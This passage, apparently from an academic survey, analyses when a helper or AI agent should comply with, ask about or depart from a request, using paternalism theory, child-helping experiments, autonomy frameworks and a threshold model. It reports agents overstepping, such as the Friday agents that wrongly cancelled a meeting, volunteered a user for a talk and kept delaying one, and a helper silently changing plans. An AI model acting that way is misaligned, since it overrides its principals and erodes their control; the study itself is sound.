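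In the museum example from *Redefining User Expectations*, a visitor wearing physiological sensors asks a robot for the Picasso, and the stakes rise in three steps. In the first step, which isn't urgent, the robot recommends Michelangelo's room to spare her a queue. The robot knows more than she does about the queue, but she is the better judge of how much she wants to see the painting, and people who ask for a famous painting by name have probably allowed for a crowd. The robot therefore can't presume that she would consent to a swap. It may still suggest one, because she can turn the suggestion down. If it led her to the Michelangelo without asking and the museum closed before she could go back, the long queue would not justify what it did.

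In the second step her blood sugar drops and the robot suggests a stop at the bar. She may not have noticed the drop, and the robot can presume that she doesn't want to faint. The stop might take a quarter of an hour, and she can still see the Picasso afterward. But the robot only has a sensor reading. She might have diabetes, know what is happening and have glucose tablets in her bag. It is also unclear what she agreed to when she put on the sensors. The example describes the sensor data as linked to her emotional states, and agreeing to let a museum record which paintings move her isn't obviously agreeing to let it monitor her health.

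In the third step, the robot detects that the visitor's heart rate is abnormal and may call a doctor or an ambulance itself. Urgency matters here mainly because it can remove the chance to ask. If she has collapsed, the robot can only presume her consent, and almost anyone would want it to make the call. She could die if it fails to call when she needs help, whereas an unnecessary call would only waste an ambulance crew's time. But if she is standing and talking, she may just have run up the stairs, and the robot can take a few seconds to ask her.

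Calling the ambulance is the most dramatic of the three departures, but it may leave the visitor more control than the first, because she can send the crew away as long as she is conscious. If the robot quietly steers her past the Picasso, she may never find out that there was anything to object to.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Philosophers discuss this kind of interference under the name of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests three conditions for one person, X, to act paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something:

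- The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X does it without Y's consent.
- X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

The second condition doesn't require Y to object, since Y may not know what is happening. The first condition is the hardest to define. In one of the entry's examples, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves it to another child with instructions to use it for the first child's benefit. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with.

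Ben's refusal to book raises the same difficulty. If he had turned Anna down at the outset, he would hardly have interfered with her liberty, because she could have booked the train herself. But he agreed, and he knows that she has stopped looking for a ticket. She may lose the chance to go if he now books nothing and keeps quiet, whereas if he tells her straight away, she can still buy a ticket and he has interfered little. His silence therefore does more to make him paternalistic than his failure to book. This fits the entry, which counts withholding information that a person has a right to among the clear cases of interference.

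People who accept some paternalism disagree about how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains soft paternalism with John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to walk across a damaged bridge. If a language barrier prevents anyone from warning him, a soft paternalist would stop him by force, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, he must be allowed to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him even then.

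The entry also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. Weak paternalists would interfere with a person's chosen means if those means are likely to defeat her ends, while strong paternalists would also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. Both would restrain a man who tries to jump out of a window because he expects to float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist would restrain him if he were jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

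### Which forms of help are paternalistic

Over-help usually fails the first condition. If Ben books a taxi along with the train tickets, Anna doesn't have to take it. He may have annoyed her or wasted her money, especially if he charged the taxi to her card, but he hasn't stopped her from doing anything she had decided to do.

Critical help can be paternalistic even though it serves an end that the principal has. If the 9:00 train is running and Ben puts Anna on a coach without asking, because he thinks the train will be late, he overrides her choice of means without her consent and for her own good. This meets all three conditions for paternalism, though it is the weak kind. It would not be paternalistic if the railway had cancelled the 9:00, because he would not have deprived her of anything, or if she had told him to use his judgement, because she would have consented.

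Hyper-critical help, in which the helper drops the request for the sake of something the principal had not considered, can be either internal or external paternalism. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* calls paternalism internal if the person's judgement is mistaken by a standard that belongs to her own point of view, including that of her "true" or "ideal" self, and external if the standard comes wholly from outside. If Anna cares about her health and has overlooked the fever, Ben can appeal to her own standard. If she has never cared about her health and he thinks she ought to, the standard is his. The two cases look the same to an observer, since Ben books nothing in either. Because the internal standard can be that of an ideal self, a helper can also easily claim to be applying it. Ben can always say that a wiser Anna would agree with him.

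### Whether to override a request

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, summarises the argument for interfering: if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. The argument is stronger for a helper than for a bystander, because a helper who carries out a harmful request takes part in the harm. Ben would be buying Anna the ticket, not just letting her travel with a fever. She also relies on him partly because he can find out things she can't, and it would be odd if he then had to ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a contractualist version, in which interference is justified if we would all agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. Most people would probably agree to let a stranger stop them at the damaged bridge.

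The reply is that all of this gives Ben reason to do something, but seldom to override Anna's request. He can ring her, tell her that she looks ill and offer to move the meeting online. If she still wants the ticket, he has dealt with any harm her not knowing would have caused, and the rest is her decision. He may refuse to buy it, as long as he tells her. Overriding the request has an advantage over warning her only when he can't reach her in time or she is in no state to understand him.

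The opposing argument is that the decision is Anna's to make, even if she gets it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kantian views on which denying an adult her own decision treats her merely as a means to her own good. Mill thought that a person's way of arranging her life is best because it is her own. If so, Ben may leave Anna worse off by keeping her at home, even if her fever goes down faster. Arneson also reports a practical objection, that permitting paternalism tends to do more harm in the long run, or at least less good, than strictly forbidding it. This objection seems more serious for a museum robot, which would apply the same policy to thousands of strangers, than for Ben, who knows Anna.

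But the practical objection is utilitarian, and Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that such objections establish a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. The objection doesn't cover cases where a helper can tell in advance that an override will do more good than harm. The objection from autonomy assumes that Anna has already decided whether to travel with a fever. If she asked for the ticket before she knew she was ill, she hasn't, and Ben doesn't violate her autonomy by waiting ten minutes while he tries to reach her. This reply works only until she answers. If she knows about the fever and still wants to go, only a hard paternalist would let Ben overrule her, and an ordinary business trip hardly seems to justify a colleague doing so.

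### Children who override adults

Mill reversed the burden of proof for children, so that anyone who objects to treating a child paternalistically has to justify the objection. Psychologists have run a series of experiments with children in the opposite role, as helpers who may know better than the person asking. In *When kids know better*, Martin and Olson (2013) tested three-year-olds with requests for objects that could not do the job. According to the Yale Daily News, the children first got to know four pairs of objects: a normal and a broken cup, a working and a dried-out marker, a real and a soft toy hammer, and a working and a plastic phone. An experimenter then said what she wanted to do, such as pour water or write a note, and asked for one of the two objects in a pair.

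According to the BPS Research Digest (2013), the 19 children in the first study handed over the requested object on 97.4% of trials when it worked. When it didn't, they handed it over on only 31.6% of trials and usually passed the working one instead, often with an explanation.

Martin and Olson ran a second study to check whether children simply like handing over things that work. When the experimenter wanted to throw the objects away, the children were willing to hand over whichever one she asked for. In a third study, the experimenter sometimes wanted a cup for cutting a circle out of play dough, for which a hole in the bottom doesn't matter. The children gave her the broken cup for that purpose but tended to refuse it when she needed one that worked. They also warned her, without being asked, when she was about to use an unsuitable object.

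In the Rome vocabulary, this is critical help. The children did not hand over the particular cup the experimenter requested, but they achieved the result the experimenter had stated. Martin and Olson call this paternalistic, but the children did not dispute the experimenter's purpose, so it is at most weak paternalism.

Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello (2019), in *Chimpanzees help others with what they want*, found a less consistent tendency among 40 German three-year-olds. An adult needed a long stick to get a marble out of a box but reached for a short one, and the child could slide either stick across. Children sent the long stick on 55% of these trials, compared with 36% in a control condition where the adult had no box to open. The difference came entirely from children who could see that the adult had a full view of both sticks. They sent the long one 78% of the time, against 38% in the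 control condition. When covers hid the sticks' lengths from the adult but not from the child, the figures were 33% and 35%.

This is surprising, because the argument for overriding a request is strongest when the helper knows something the other person doesn't. Hepach and colleagues had considered beforehand that the covers might make children wonder whether they themselves were missing something. If so, the children's caution was sensible, though in this case they were wrong.

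Hepach and colleagues also tested eight chimpanzees with a similar apparatus. When another chimpanzee reached for the useless tool, they sent the useful one about half the time, whether or not there was juice to get (49% and 53%), so they did not reliably correct or follow the request. With so few animals, the result is weak support for the idea that chimpanzees help others get what they want, while children help others get what they need.

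Many children also expect other helpers to correct a mistaken request. Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, told 502 children aged 3 to 12 a story in which Alex unknowingly asks Taylor for a cup with a hole in it. When Alex wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children predicted that Taylor would hand over the other cup. When Alex only wanted to keep a ball from rolling away, 31 of 74 did. In a second study, 77 of 129 children expected this kind of correction between classmates, but only 45 of 120 expected it between enemies. Many of the children apparently thought an enemy would hand over exactly what was requested.

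None of these studies involves an interest that the person asking had left out. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (Martin, Lin and Olson, 2016) came closer, in a study of 100 five-year-olds. Each participant watched what appeared to be a live video of another child asking for chocolate. In one condition, the child's mother then came in and reminded the child that chocolate always made them sick, and the child agreed. Of the 20 participants who saw this, 15 sent fruit snacks instead. When the mother mentioned the sickness but not the chocolate, 5 of 20 did so.

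The result changed when the alternative was carrots. Even after hearing that chocolate made the other child sick, 15 of 20 participants sent it, about as many as the 17 of 20 who sent it without the warning. When the child on the screen asked for carrots, 15 of 20 sent carrots, so participants were not just ignoring what the other child wanted or sending what they would have liked themselves.

Sending fruit snacks looks like hyper-critical help, since the participants withheld the chocolate to protect the other child's health. But if the child on the screen mainly wanted something sweet, the fruit snacks provided it by other means, so sending them was also critical help. Carrots would have served only the child's health, and few participants were willing to send them. It is also unclear how much health motivated the participants. Of the 15 who sent fruit snacks, only four mentioned the risk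 of sickness when the experimenter asked them why. Martin and colleagues note that some may have wanted to avoid blame if the other child fell ill.

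## Why well-meant initiative causes conflict, and how the level of collaboration changes

Anna can object to Ben's help even when it is not paternalistic. If he books her on a coach after the railway cancels the 9:00 train, he doesn't deprive her of anything, but she expected a train ticket and got a coach ticket. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a collaborative conflict because it comes from the helper's willingness to help the principal "better and more deeply" than she asked.

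They describe the conflict as a mismatch of goals. The principal wants the helper to perform a certain action, but the helper performs, or intends to perform, a different one for her sake. This description fits critical help, but it fits over-help less well, because a helper who books both trains and a taxi has done everything Anna wanted. There is a conflict only if she also wanted him to do nothing beyond what she asked, or if the taxi interferes with something else.

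Castelfranchi and Falcone (2002), in *Conflicts within and for Collaboration*, distinguish conflicts about the kind of delegation, about the level of autonomy and about initiative. Anna and Ben could have all three over a single trip. She may be counting on him to book because he always does, though he never agreed to. She may think she left him no choice of train, while he thinks he can choose. And she may not want him to order taxis for her without being asked.

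### Why most of these conflicts dissolve

Falcone and Castelfranchi expect people to settle most collaborative conflicts quickly, partly because the helper means well. Ben has no interest of his own to defend, so if Anna shows him that the coach is a bad idea, he has no reason to insist on it.

They also think the helper is normally entitled to take the initiative, meaning that both parties have common knowledge that the principal is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. If Anna has told Ben to use his judgement, or if he has rerouted her trips for years and she has always thanked him, she expects him to find a way round a cancelled train, so the conflict is only apparent.

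Entitlement requires common knowledge, so it isn't enough that the principal happens not to mind. Suppose Anna would be happy for Ben to book a coach but has never told him. He isn't entitled to book one, and if he is careful he will interrupt her to ask. It is worse if the last coach he booked annoyed her, but she was too polite to say so and he took her silence for approval. He will book another, sure that he is allowed to, and she will think he ought to know better.

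The formal definition is also too narrow for the argument, because it covers only the task the principal delegated. Ben's entitlement to book a coach must come from elsewhere, such as his job, an earlier conversation or the pair's usual practice. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this by saying that entitlement can be implicit, but a new colleague or machine has little shared history to draw on.

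Their expectation that most conflicts go away therefore seems most likely to hold for people who already know each other. They give no data for it, and *Redefining User Expectations* reports that visitors became less satisfied with the museum robot as it acted more autonomously, though more satisfied with the tour.

Entitlement is also limited because it binds only the principal. Anna can let Ben act as he sees fit, but she can't promise that nobody else has made plans that depend on her train.

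### When other people have planned around the request

A plan usually consists of many actions, and several people may be carrying them out. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that if one person changes a part without reconsidering the whole, the change can interfere with other parts or duplicate them. Interference may make the whole plan fail, and duplication wastes time and money.

Suppose the client, Carla, has agreed to meet Anna off the 9:00 at Milan station and drive her to the office. When the railway cancels the train, Ben's coach leaves Anna at a depot across town while Carla waits on the platform. Carla can see from the departure board that the 9:00 isn't running, so she may well wait for the next train, which Anna isn't on either.

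Duplication usually does less harm. Suppose Carla can't drive that day. Ben orders a taxi for Anna, and so does Dario, Carla's assistant, who also likes to think ahead. Two taxis arrive and somebody pays for the empty one. But if each man notices the other's order and cancels his own to avoid the duplication, no taxi comes. Both men made sensible decisions each time, and more goodwill would not have helped. They needed to message each other or to have a rule about which of them gives way.

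Literal help avoids much of this because it is predictable. Anyone who knows that Anna asked for the 9:00 can work out what Ben will do and plan around it. If he does something else, they will all have a false belief until somebody corrects it. The same thing can happen even when Ben does what he was asked. If Anna asks him only to get her to Milan by 12:30, the 8:10 is well within his task, but if she has told Carla to expect her on the 9:00, Anna will still spend most of an hour waiting on the platform. Open delegation, which leaves the means to the helper, carries some of the same risk as critical help.

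In a small plan the remedy is simple. Ben tells Anna about the coach, and Anna rings Carla. This works only because Anna knows both parts of the plan. Suppose instead that Anna has left the arrangements in Milan to Dario and asked him to have someone meet her. Now Ben knows about the coach, Dario knows that Carla is at the station, and Anna knows neither. If Ben tells Anna about the coach, she will see nothing wrong with it. His news has to reach Dario, but Ben may not know that Dario exists.

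This problem comes with a truly distributed plan, and it grows quickly with the number of helpers. Two helpers have one pair of parts that might clash, five have 10 pairs, and ten have 45. In most pairs the two parts are unrelated, but a helper who wants to change one part can't tell which of the others depend on it.

### Disagreements about results and about rank

Sometimes the principal objects because she knows or believes that the helper's action won't have the results he expects. For example, Ben expects the coach to arrive at 12:30, the time in the timetable, but Anna once took it on a Friday and it was an hour late. They want the same thing, and nobody else's plans are at stake. Asking whether Ben was entitled to act doesn't help much here, because Anna can have told him to use his judgement and still think his judgement wrong.

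Evidence can settle a disagreement like this if there is time to look at it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's phrase "knows or believes" allows for a principal who is mistaken. Anna's coach may have been late by chance, and Ben may have a month of arrival times. In that case, she would be better off if his view prevailed.

The remaining source of conflict that Falcone and Castelfranchi list is role and status. They expect serious conflicts especially in organisations and between roles, and they admit that this goes beyond their analysis of plans. Anna may agree that the coach will be on time and won't upset anyone's plans, and still think that Ben shouldn't have been the one to book it. She would probably say so more readily if he were a temp on his first day than a colleague of equal rank.

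In the 2002 chapter, Castelfranchi and Falcone bring roles partly back into the theory by treating a role as a class of delegated tasks. A travel clerk's role would consist of booking tickets, changing them and so on, so a clerk who moves a meeting has gone outside it. This explains the complaint "that's not your job", but status seems to matter separately, because Anna might accept a change of route from her manager that she would resent from the temp, even though rerouting her is neither person's job.

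The chapter also covers people who systematically break rules in ways that serve the organisation. For example, a company may require a manager's signature for every ticket change, while everyone, including the manager, expects the travel desk to ignore this rule when a train is cancelled at seven in the morning. The manager can still invoke the rule against the clerk if the new booking goes wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone consider such conflicts very important for how organisations evolve, presumably because they reveal which rules may need rewriting.

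Another kind of conflict, which fits none of these sources, arises when the helper and the principal disagree about how much the principal's goals matter. Suppose Ben moves the meeting online because Anna has a fever. She agrees that she will recover faster at home, Carla is happy with a video call, and Anna had told Ben to look after her as he saw fit. Anna may still be furious, because the contract mattered more to her than a few days of illness. This kind of disagreement can hardly arise when the helper is only finding another way to the result the principal asked for. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for it by saying that there are "at least" two ways for a helper to endanger the principal's goals, but it deserves to be listed separately when the help is hyper-critical.

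### How either side can adjust the helper's autonomy

People often change how they work together after a conflict of this kind. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper described the levels of delegation and help but left open how they vary over time. Their 2001 paper, *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, takes up that question as "adjustable social autonomy" and argues that adjustment is bilateral, bidirectional and multidimensional.

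The adjustment is bilateral because both the helper and the principal can change how much the helper decides, and bidirectional because either can increase or reduce the helper's autonomy. The dimensions are how open the delegation is, whether the helper may reopen the negotiation, how the principal controls the work, and how strong the delegation is. Control is broader here than in the 1999 paper because Falcone and Castelfranchi include intervention as well as feedback. Anna might let Ben choose any train he likes but insist on a message before he pays, so that she can stop him. This gives him more autonomy in one respect and less in another, so a single score for his autonomy would be misleading.

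Falcone and Castelfranchi attribute the principal's adjustments to a crisis of trust. In their 1999 paper, they explain that trusting a helper means trusting several of its abilities. A principal who delegates openly trusts the helper to find or build a plan, choose between plans, stick to the chosen one, secure the resources it needs and check the outcome. If she trusts only some of these abilities, she can take back the tasks that depend on the others.

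If the coach was on time but stopped in the wrong place, Anna has learned that Ben is good at finding connections but doesn't know her arrangements. If she specified the next train down to the seat, she would take away the decision he makes well. She would do better to tell him who is meeting her, or to have him report any change before it takes effect.

"Crisis" is an odd word for cases in which the principal hands over more. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of blind people using a navigation robot, found that over three weeks some participants who had at first preferred to handle encounters with other people themselves began to leave selected ones to the robot. Others delegated a great deal throughout. Participants also tended to delegate in noisy or crowded places, where their voices carried less well, so their choices depended on circumstances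 as well as trust.

Older people's preferences about robotic furniture also seem to depend on circumstances. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full and with routines such as taking medication, but otherwise preferred the system to wait for a request. They often wanted it to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. These preferences can change from moment to moment even if trust in the furniture doesn't, because a surprise is more dangerous when a heavy object is moving.

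The helper adjusts its own autonomy for different reasons. Falcone and Castelfranchi say it does so because it disagrees with the trust it has received. It trusts itself or the circumstances more or less than the principal does. If Anna tells Ben to get her to Milan however he likes, and he doesn't know which services will run during a strike, he may hand the choice back to her. If she specifies the 9:00 train and he knows about the track works, he may take over a choice she had kept for herself.

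In both cases Ben has less confidence in the circumstances than Anna does. During the strike he reduces his autonomy because he doubts any plan he could make himself, but on the day of the track works he increases it because he doubts Anna's plan.

A helper therefore needs a fair idea of its own abilities. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) designed an experiment in which a robot learned how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model users. They aimed to show that this self-trust would let the robot keep users satisfied even as that ability got worse.

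Anna usually reduces Ben's autonomy by telling him, but Ben can increase it just by acting, so she may find out only later or not at all. Each side's adjustments can also make the other's worse. If Anna reacts to the coach by specifying every detail of her next trip, more details can turn out wrong, which gives Ben more occasions to depart from her instructions.

### What each form of help leaves the principal to check

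Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish three kinds of autonomy. With executive autonomy, the helper decides only how to carry out a plan the principal has specified. With planning autonomy, it chooses its own plan for reaching the delegated goal. With goal autonomy, it may have or find goals. In *Tuning the Collaboration Level with Autonomous Agents* (2001), they hold that the theory of adjusting autonomy is strictly related to that of the levels of help. The matches in the table and the checks in the last column are inferences from the definitions.

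| Form of help | Autonomy the helper takes | What the principal must check |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Execution, and planning if she left the means open | That the action took place and had its result |
| Sub-help | No more than she gave, perhaps less | Which part is missing |
| Over-help | Planning in parts of her plan that she had not handed over | Whether someone else had already done the extra part, and what it cost |
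| Critical help | Planning, even where she had fixed the means | That the result holds and the new means fit everyone else's part |
| Critical sub-help | The same planning, for only part of the result | What is missing, and how the new means fit |
| Critical over-help | Planning in the helper's part and in others | How the new means fit, and whether the extra part duplicates anything |
| Hyper-critical help | Choice of goals on her behalf | Whether the interest is really hers and outweighs her request, and what she can still rescue |

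Anna can check literal help by looking at the tickets. To check critical help, she may have to ring Carla, because the coach ticket doesn't show who is waiting where. To check hyper-critical help, she has to ask Ben for his reasons. So the more autonomy Ben takes, the more work Anna has to do to check his help, which uses up some of the time she hoped to save by delegating.

Who does the checking also matters more. If Ben checks his own work after giving critical help, he will confirm that the coach is running and that she has a seat, but he can't check whether the coach suits an arrangement he has never heard of. Leaving the check to the helper is reasonable while the helper follows instructions, but it becomes risky once the helper starts to change them. Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2002 analysis leaves out conflicts about the delegation of control, although many of the other conflicts come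 to light only through a check.

Cantucci and colleagues also use a stricter notion of autonomy, as the possibility that a helper will unexpectedly depart from what someone requested, including by refusing. Choosing between three evening trains with Anna's full permission counts as autonomy by the 1999 standard, because she has left the helper a decision, but it hardly counts by this one. The stricter notion is closer to what worries principals, who seldom complain about choices they knowingly delegated.

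### Acting together without a request

The Rome theory starts with a task that one agent hands to another, so anything outside that task needs a separate name. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity, by contrast, people act together, and their readiness to help each other is part of what makes the activity shared.

*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) applies the account to robots and software agents, and illustrates it with two flatmates, John and Bob, who agree to clean their living room. Both are committed to cleaning it together and to supporting each other's efforts, and each responds to what the other intends and does. If Bob lifts the sofa so that John can vacuum underneath, calling this over-help would be strange, because John never gave him a limited task to exceed.

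The commitment to support has limits. If helping Bob with the windows would take John an extra hour, he may decide not to, but he has to weigh the extra time against his obligation to the joint activity. Cila also takes a condition from the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, that people who cooperate fully don't interfere with each other's contributions. Carla's wasted wait at the station would violate that condition, even though Ben meant the coach as a kindness.

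Bratman requires the participants' subplans to mesh, meaning that it must be possible to carry them all out. John and Bob's don't mesh if John insists on ecological cleaning products and Bob insists on the cheap ones they have at home. The condition also rules out deception, so Bob can't secretly add chemicals to the bucket. This is stricter than the Rome theory, in which a helper who silently changes the plan may still have given critical help. For Bratman, a helper who hides the change is no longer fully acting together with the principal.

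Ordinary delegation often falls short of this standard even when everybody is honest. Bratman calls it "prepackaged cooperation" when people fit their plans together in advance and then play their parts without further interaction, as when John vacuums before work and Bob mops in the evening. Anna's arrangement with Ben is much like this. If they had stayed in touch all morning, she would have heard about the coach in time to ring Carla, but she had asked him to book the train so that she could get on with her slides.

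His account also focuses on pairs of equals and excludes groups with a structure of authority, such as an orchestra following its conductor. It is therefore little help with conflicts of rank, or with a plan that involves Anna, Ben, Carla and Dario. It describes Anna and Ben well if they plan the trip together, but the Rome theory describes them better once Anna hands the booking to Ben and leaves the room.

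### A scale of the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's role at each: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

They illustrate the levels with one agent that is asked to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan the agent has drafted, divides the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. As a consultant, the user gives feedback when the agent, which leads the work, asks for it, and can request changes but may be unable to take control.

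The scale grades the user's involvement, whereas the Rome classification compares what the helper did with what the principal asked. An agent whose user only observes could book exactly the 9:00, giving literal help at the highest level of autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent could point out the track works and propose the coach. Feng and colleagues allow such an agent to suggest actions as long as it waits for approval, so it can offer critical help without carrying it out. To predict whether an agent will surprise people, a designer needs both classifications, because the user's role largely determines whether they learn of a departure from the request before or after it happens.

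Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a decision for the developer, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. In the Rome theory, by contrast, the helper can change its own autonomy during a task. The developer's setting is then only a starting point, unless something prevents the agent from exceeding it.

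Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean what an agent is able to do, which is separate from its autonomy. An agent that has only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. Restricting an agent's tools prevents some unwanted help without anyone having to watch it, since an agent without access to a taxi service can't order a second taxi. But the same restriction can prevent useful help, because an agent that can buy only train tickets can't book the coach when the railway cancels the 9:00.

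## Deciding whether to comply, ask or depart

Limiting a helper's tools rules out some unwanted help in advance, but a helper who can book the coach still has to decide whether to. Ben can decide in four steps. First, he infers what Anna wants from the trip, which is to be in Milan by 12:30 and home that night. He then predicts what her literal request will achieve, and on the day of the track works it will get her there at 13:00. Next, he looks for alternatives, such as the 8:10, a coach or a video call. Finally, he complies with the request, asks her about it, or departs from it.

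If Ben expects the 9:00 to arrive on time, he usually has nothing to decide. If he expects it to be late, he could still be wrong to think the 8:10 would serve Anna better. She may care more about being on the 9:00 than about the deadline, because Carla is meeting her off that train. The railway may have finished the works early. The 8:10 may clash with something else in Anna's morning. If Ben is 90% sure he is right about each of these three points, and they are independent, he is only about 73% sure that the 8:10 would serve her better.

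### How sure a helper needs to be

A small model shows whether 73% is enough. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Ben's reading of the situation is right with probability q. If he departs from the request, Anna gains G when he is right and loses L when he is wrong. If he asks, the question costs c, mostly in interruption, and her answer reveals the truth. He then departs if he was right and complies if he was wrong. Literal compliance is worth 0, so G and L measure how much better or worse a departure is than doing what she said. The three options are worth:

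- Comply: 0
- Depart: qG − (1 − q)L
- Ask: qG − c

Suppose G = 10, L = 30 and c = 2. Asking is better than complying when 10q > 2, which means q is above 0.2. Departing is better than asking when (1 − q) × 30 < 2, which means q is above about 0.93. Ben should therefore comply below 0.2, depart above 0.93 and ask in between, so at 73% he should ring Anna.

G has no effect on the upper threshold. If Ben is right, Anna gets the benefit whether or not he asks first, so not asking saves only the trouble of asking. A very good alternative is therefore a reason to ask her about it, but not a reason to go ahead without asking.

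If Ben can't ask, he should depart only when q is above L/(G + L), which is 0.75 here. At 73% he would have to book the 9:00. The range of q in which asking is best narrows as the burden of asking, c, increases, and disappears when c reaches 7.5.

So far we have assumed that Anna doesn't mind a departure as long as it works. If any departure she hasn't authorised carries a penalty of 1, even when it is correct, the upper threshold rises to about 0.97. If the penalty is 2, the same as for asking a question, Ben should never depart without asking, however sure he is. Anna can remove this penalty by telling Ben to use his judgement.

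The choice of 0 as the value of compliance matters too. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Freedman, Levine and colleagues) instead measures a robot's help against what the person would have managed alone. In its example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot, so the robot's helpfulness is 3, or a third of the original nine steps. A robot that keeps dropping the flour can have negative helpfulness. By this measure, Ben's coach may count as helpful because it saved Anna from booking anything herself, even if the train she asked for would have served her better. The measure is therefore good for deciding whether to have a helper, but poor for judging whether the helper should have departed from a request.

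### Slow answers, wrong answers and acts that are hard to undo

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) describe deciding when to act, ask, wait, refuse or hand over control as an established problem that still applies to today's agents. They argue that models of this decision must now account for uncertain tool outcomes, whether actions can be reversed, permissions, and whether a human is available. In the small model, uncertain outcomes lower q, irreversible acts raise L, a missing permission adds a penalty for departing, and an unavailable principal makes asking less useful.

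The table shows how the two thresholds move when one assumption changes at a time.

| What changes | Comply when q is below | Depart without asking when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Any unauthorised departure costs 1 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Half of Anna's answers come too late | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Anna gives the wrong answer one time in ten | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| A wrong departure costs 300 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
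| A wrong departure costs 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If only half of Anna's answers come in time, Ben has to ask two questions, on average, for every answer he can use, so each useful answer effectively costs 4. This narrows the range in which he should ask at both ends. When no answer comes in time, he has to do what he would have done without asking, departing above 0.75 and complying below it. If fewer than about 27% of her answers come in time, he shouldn't ask at all.

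Wrong answers have a similar effect. Anna may approve a bad coach or turn down a good one because she is in a hurry and hasn't understood the question. Mirsky and colleagues warn that handing a decision to a person doesn't help if they lack the context, time or expertise for it, and that repeated requests for approval are a burden.

The last two rows concern how easily Anna can recover from a mistake. If Ben moves her to a train with free cancellation, she loses little if he is wrong, so he can act when he is only a third sure. If he cancels the meeting and the client signs with someone else, even being 95% sure isn't enough. Complying can also be irreversible. A non-refundable ticket for a train that arrives too late wastes money, so avoiding it is worth more and G is higher.

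In the model, Ben also knows q, but people and machines are often overconfident. Suppose he feels 95% sure in cases where he is right only 80% of the time. He departs without asking because he expects a gain of 8. The average gain is only 2, and asking would have brought 6. If he is right only 70% of the time, departing leaves Anna worse off on average than blind obedience would. With these numbers, too much doubt does less harm. A helper who is right 97% of the time but feels only 50% sure will ask, and the average gain is 7.7 instead of the 8.8 from departing.

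### The two thresholds in a calendar program

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same kind of reasoning in 1999 to software that shares the initiative with its user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* sets out twelve principles and illustrates them with LookOut, a program that worked alongside the Outlook email and calendar system. Horvitz's team initially trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

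Horvitz assigns a utility to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the action. The program should act when that probability is above the point where the lines cross. Adding a line for asking normally produces two thresholds, and the program should ask when the probability falls between them. If the action is opening a calendar, asking a user who doesn't want it does less harm than opening it, but asking a user who does want it brings less benefit than opening it straight away.

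The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. Someone concentrating on another task will find an unwanted window more annoying, so the program should be surer before it opens one. Someone in a rush loses more if the program fails to act, so it should act sooner. Users of LookOut could also set the two thresholds themselves, so the designer didn't have to guess how much each user minds an interruption.

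The user carries on as before if LookOut does nothing, whereas Anna has no ticket unless Ben acts. LookOut's mistakes also do little harm, since the user can close the window.

Some of the principles add options that the three-way choice leaves out. One is to do less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. Ben could similarly buy a flexible ticket valid on both the 8:10 and the 9:00. He would pay a little more, but he wouldn't have to know which train Anna prefers. Another is to choose the right moment. Horvitz found that users wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help with scheduling, and LookOut could delay its offers to match. Horvitz gives data on this timing but doesn't test whether the thresholds left users better off.

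### When the principal does not answer

Asking Anna once and then waiting works only if she replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a research group in California whose members each had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers. An early version learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask its user. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while the other participants sat in the meeting room.

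The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. When the time ran out, one user's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third followed a rule it had learned and delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

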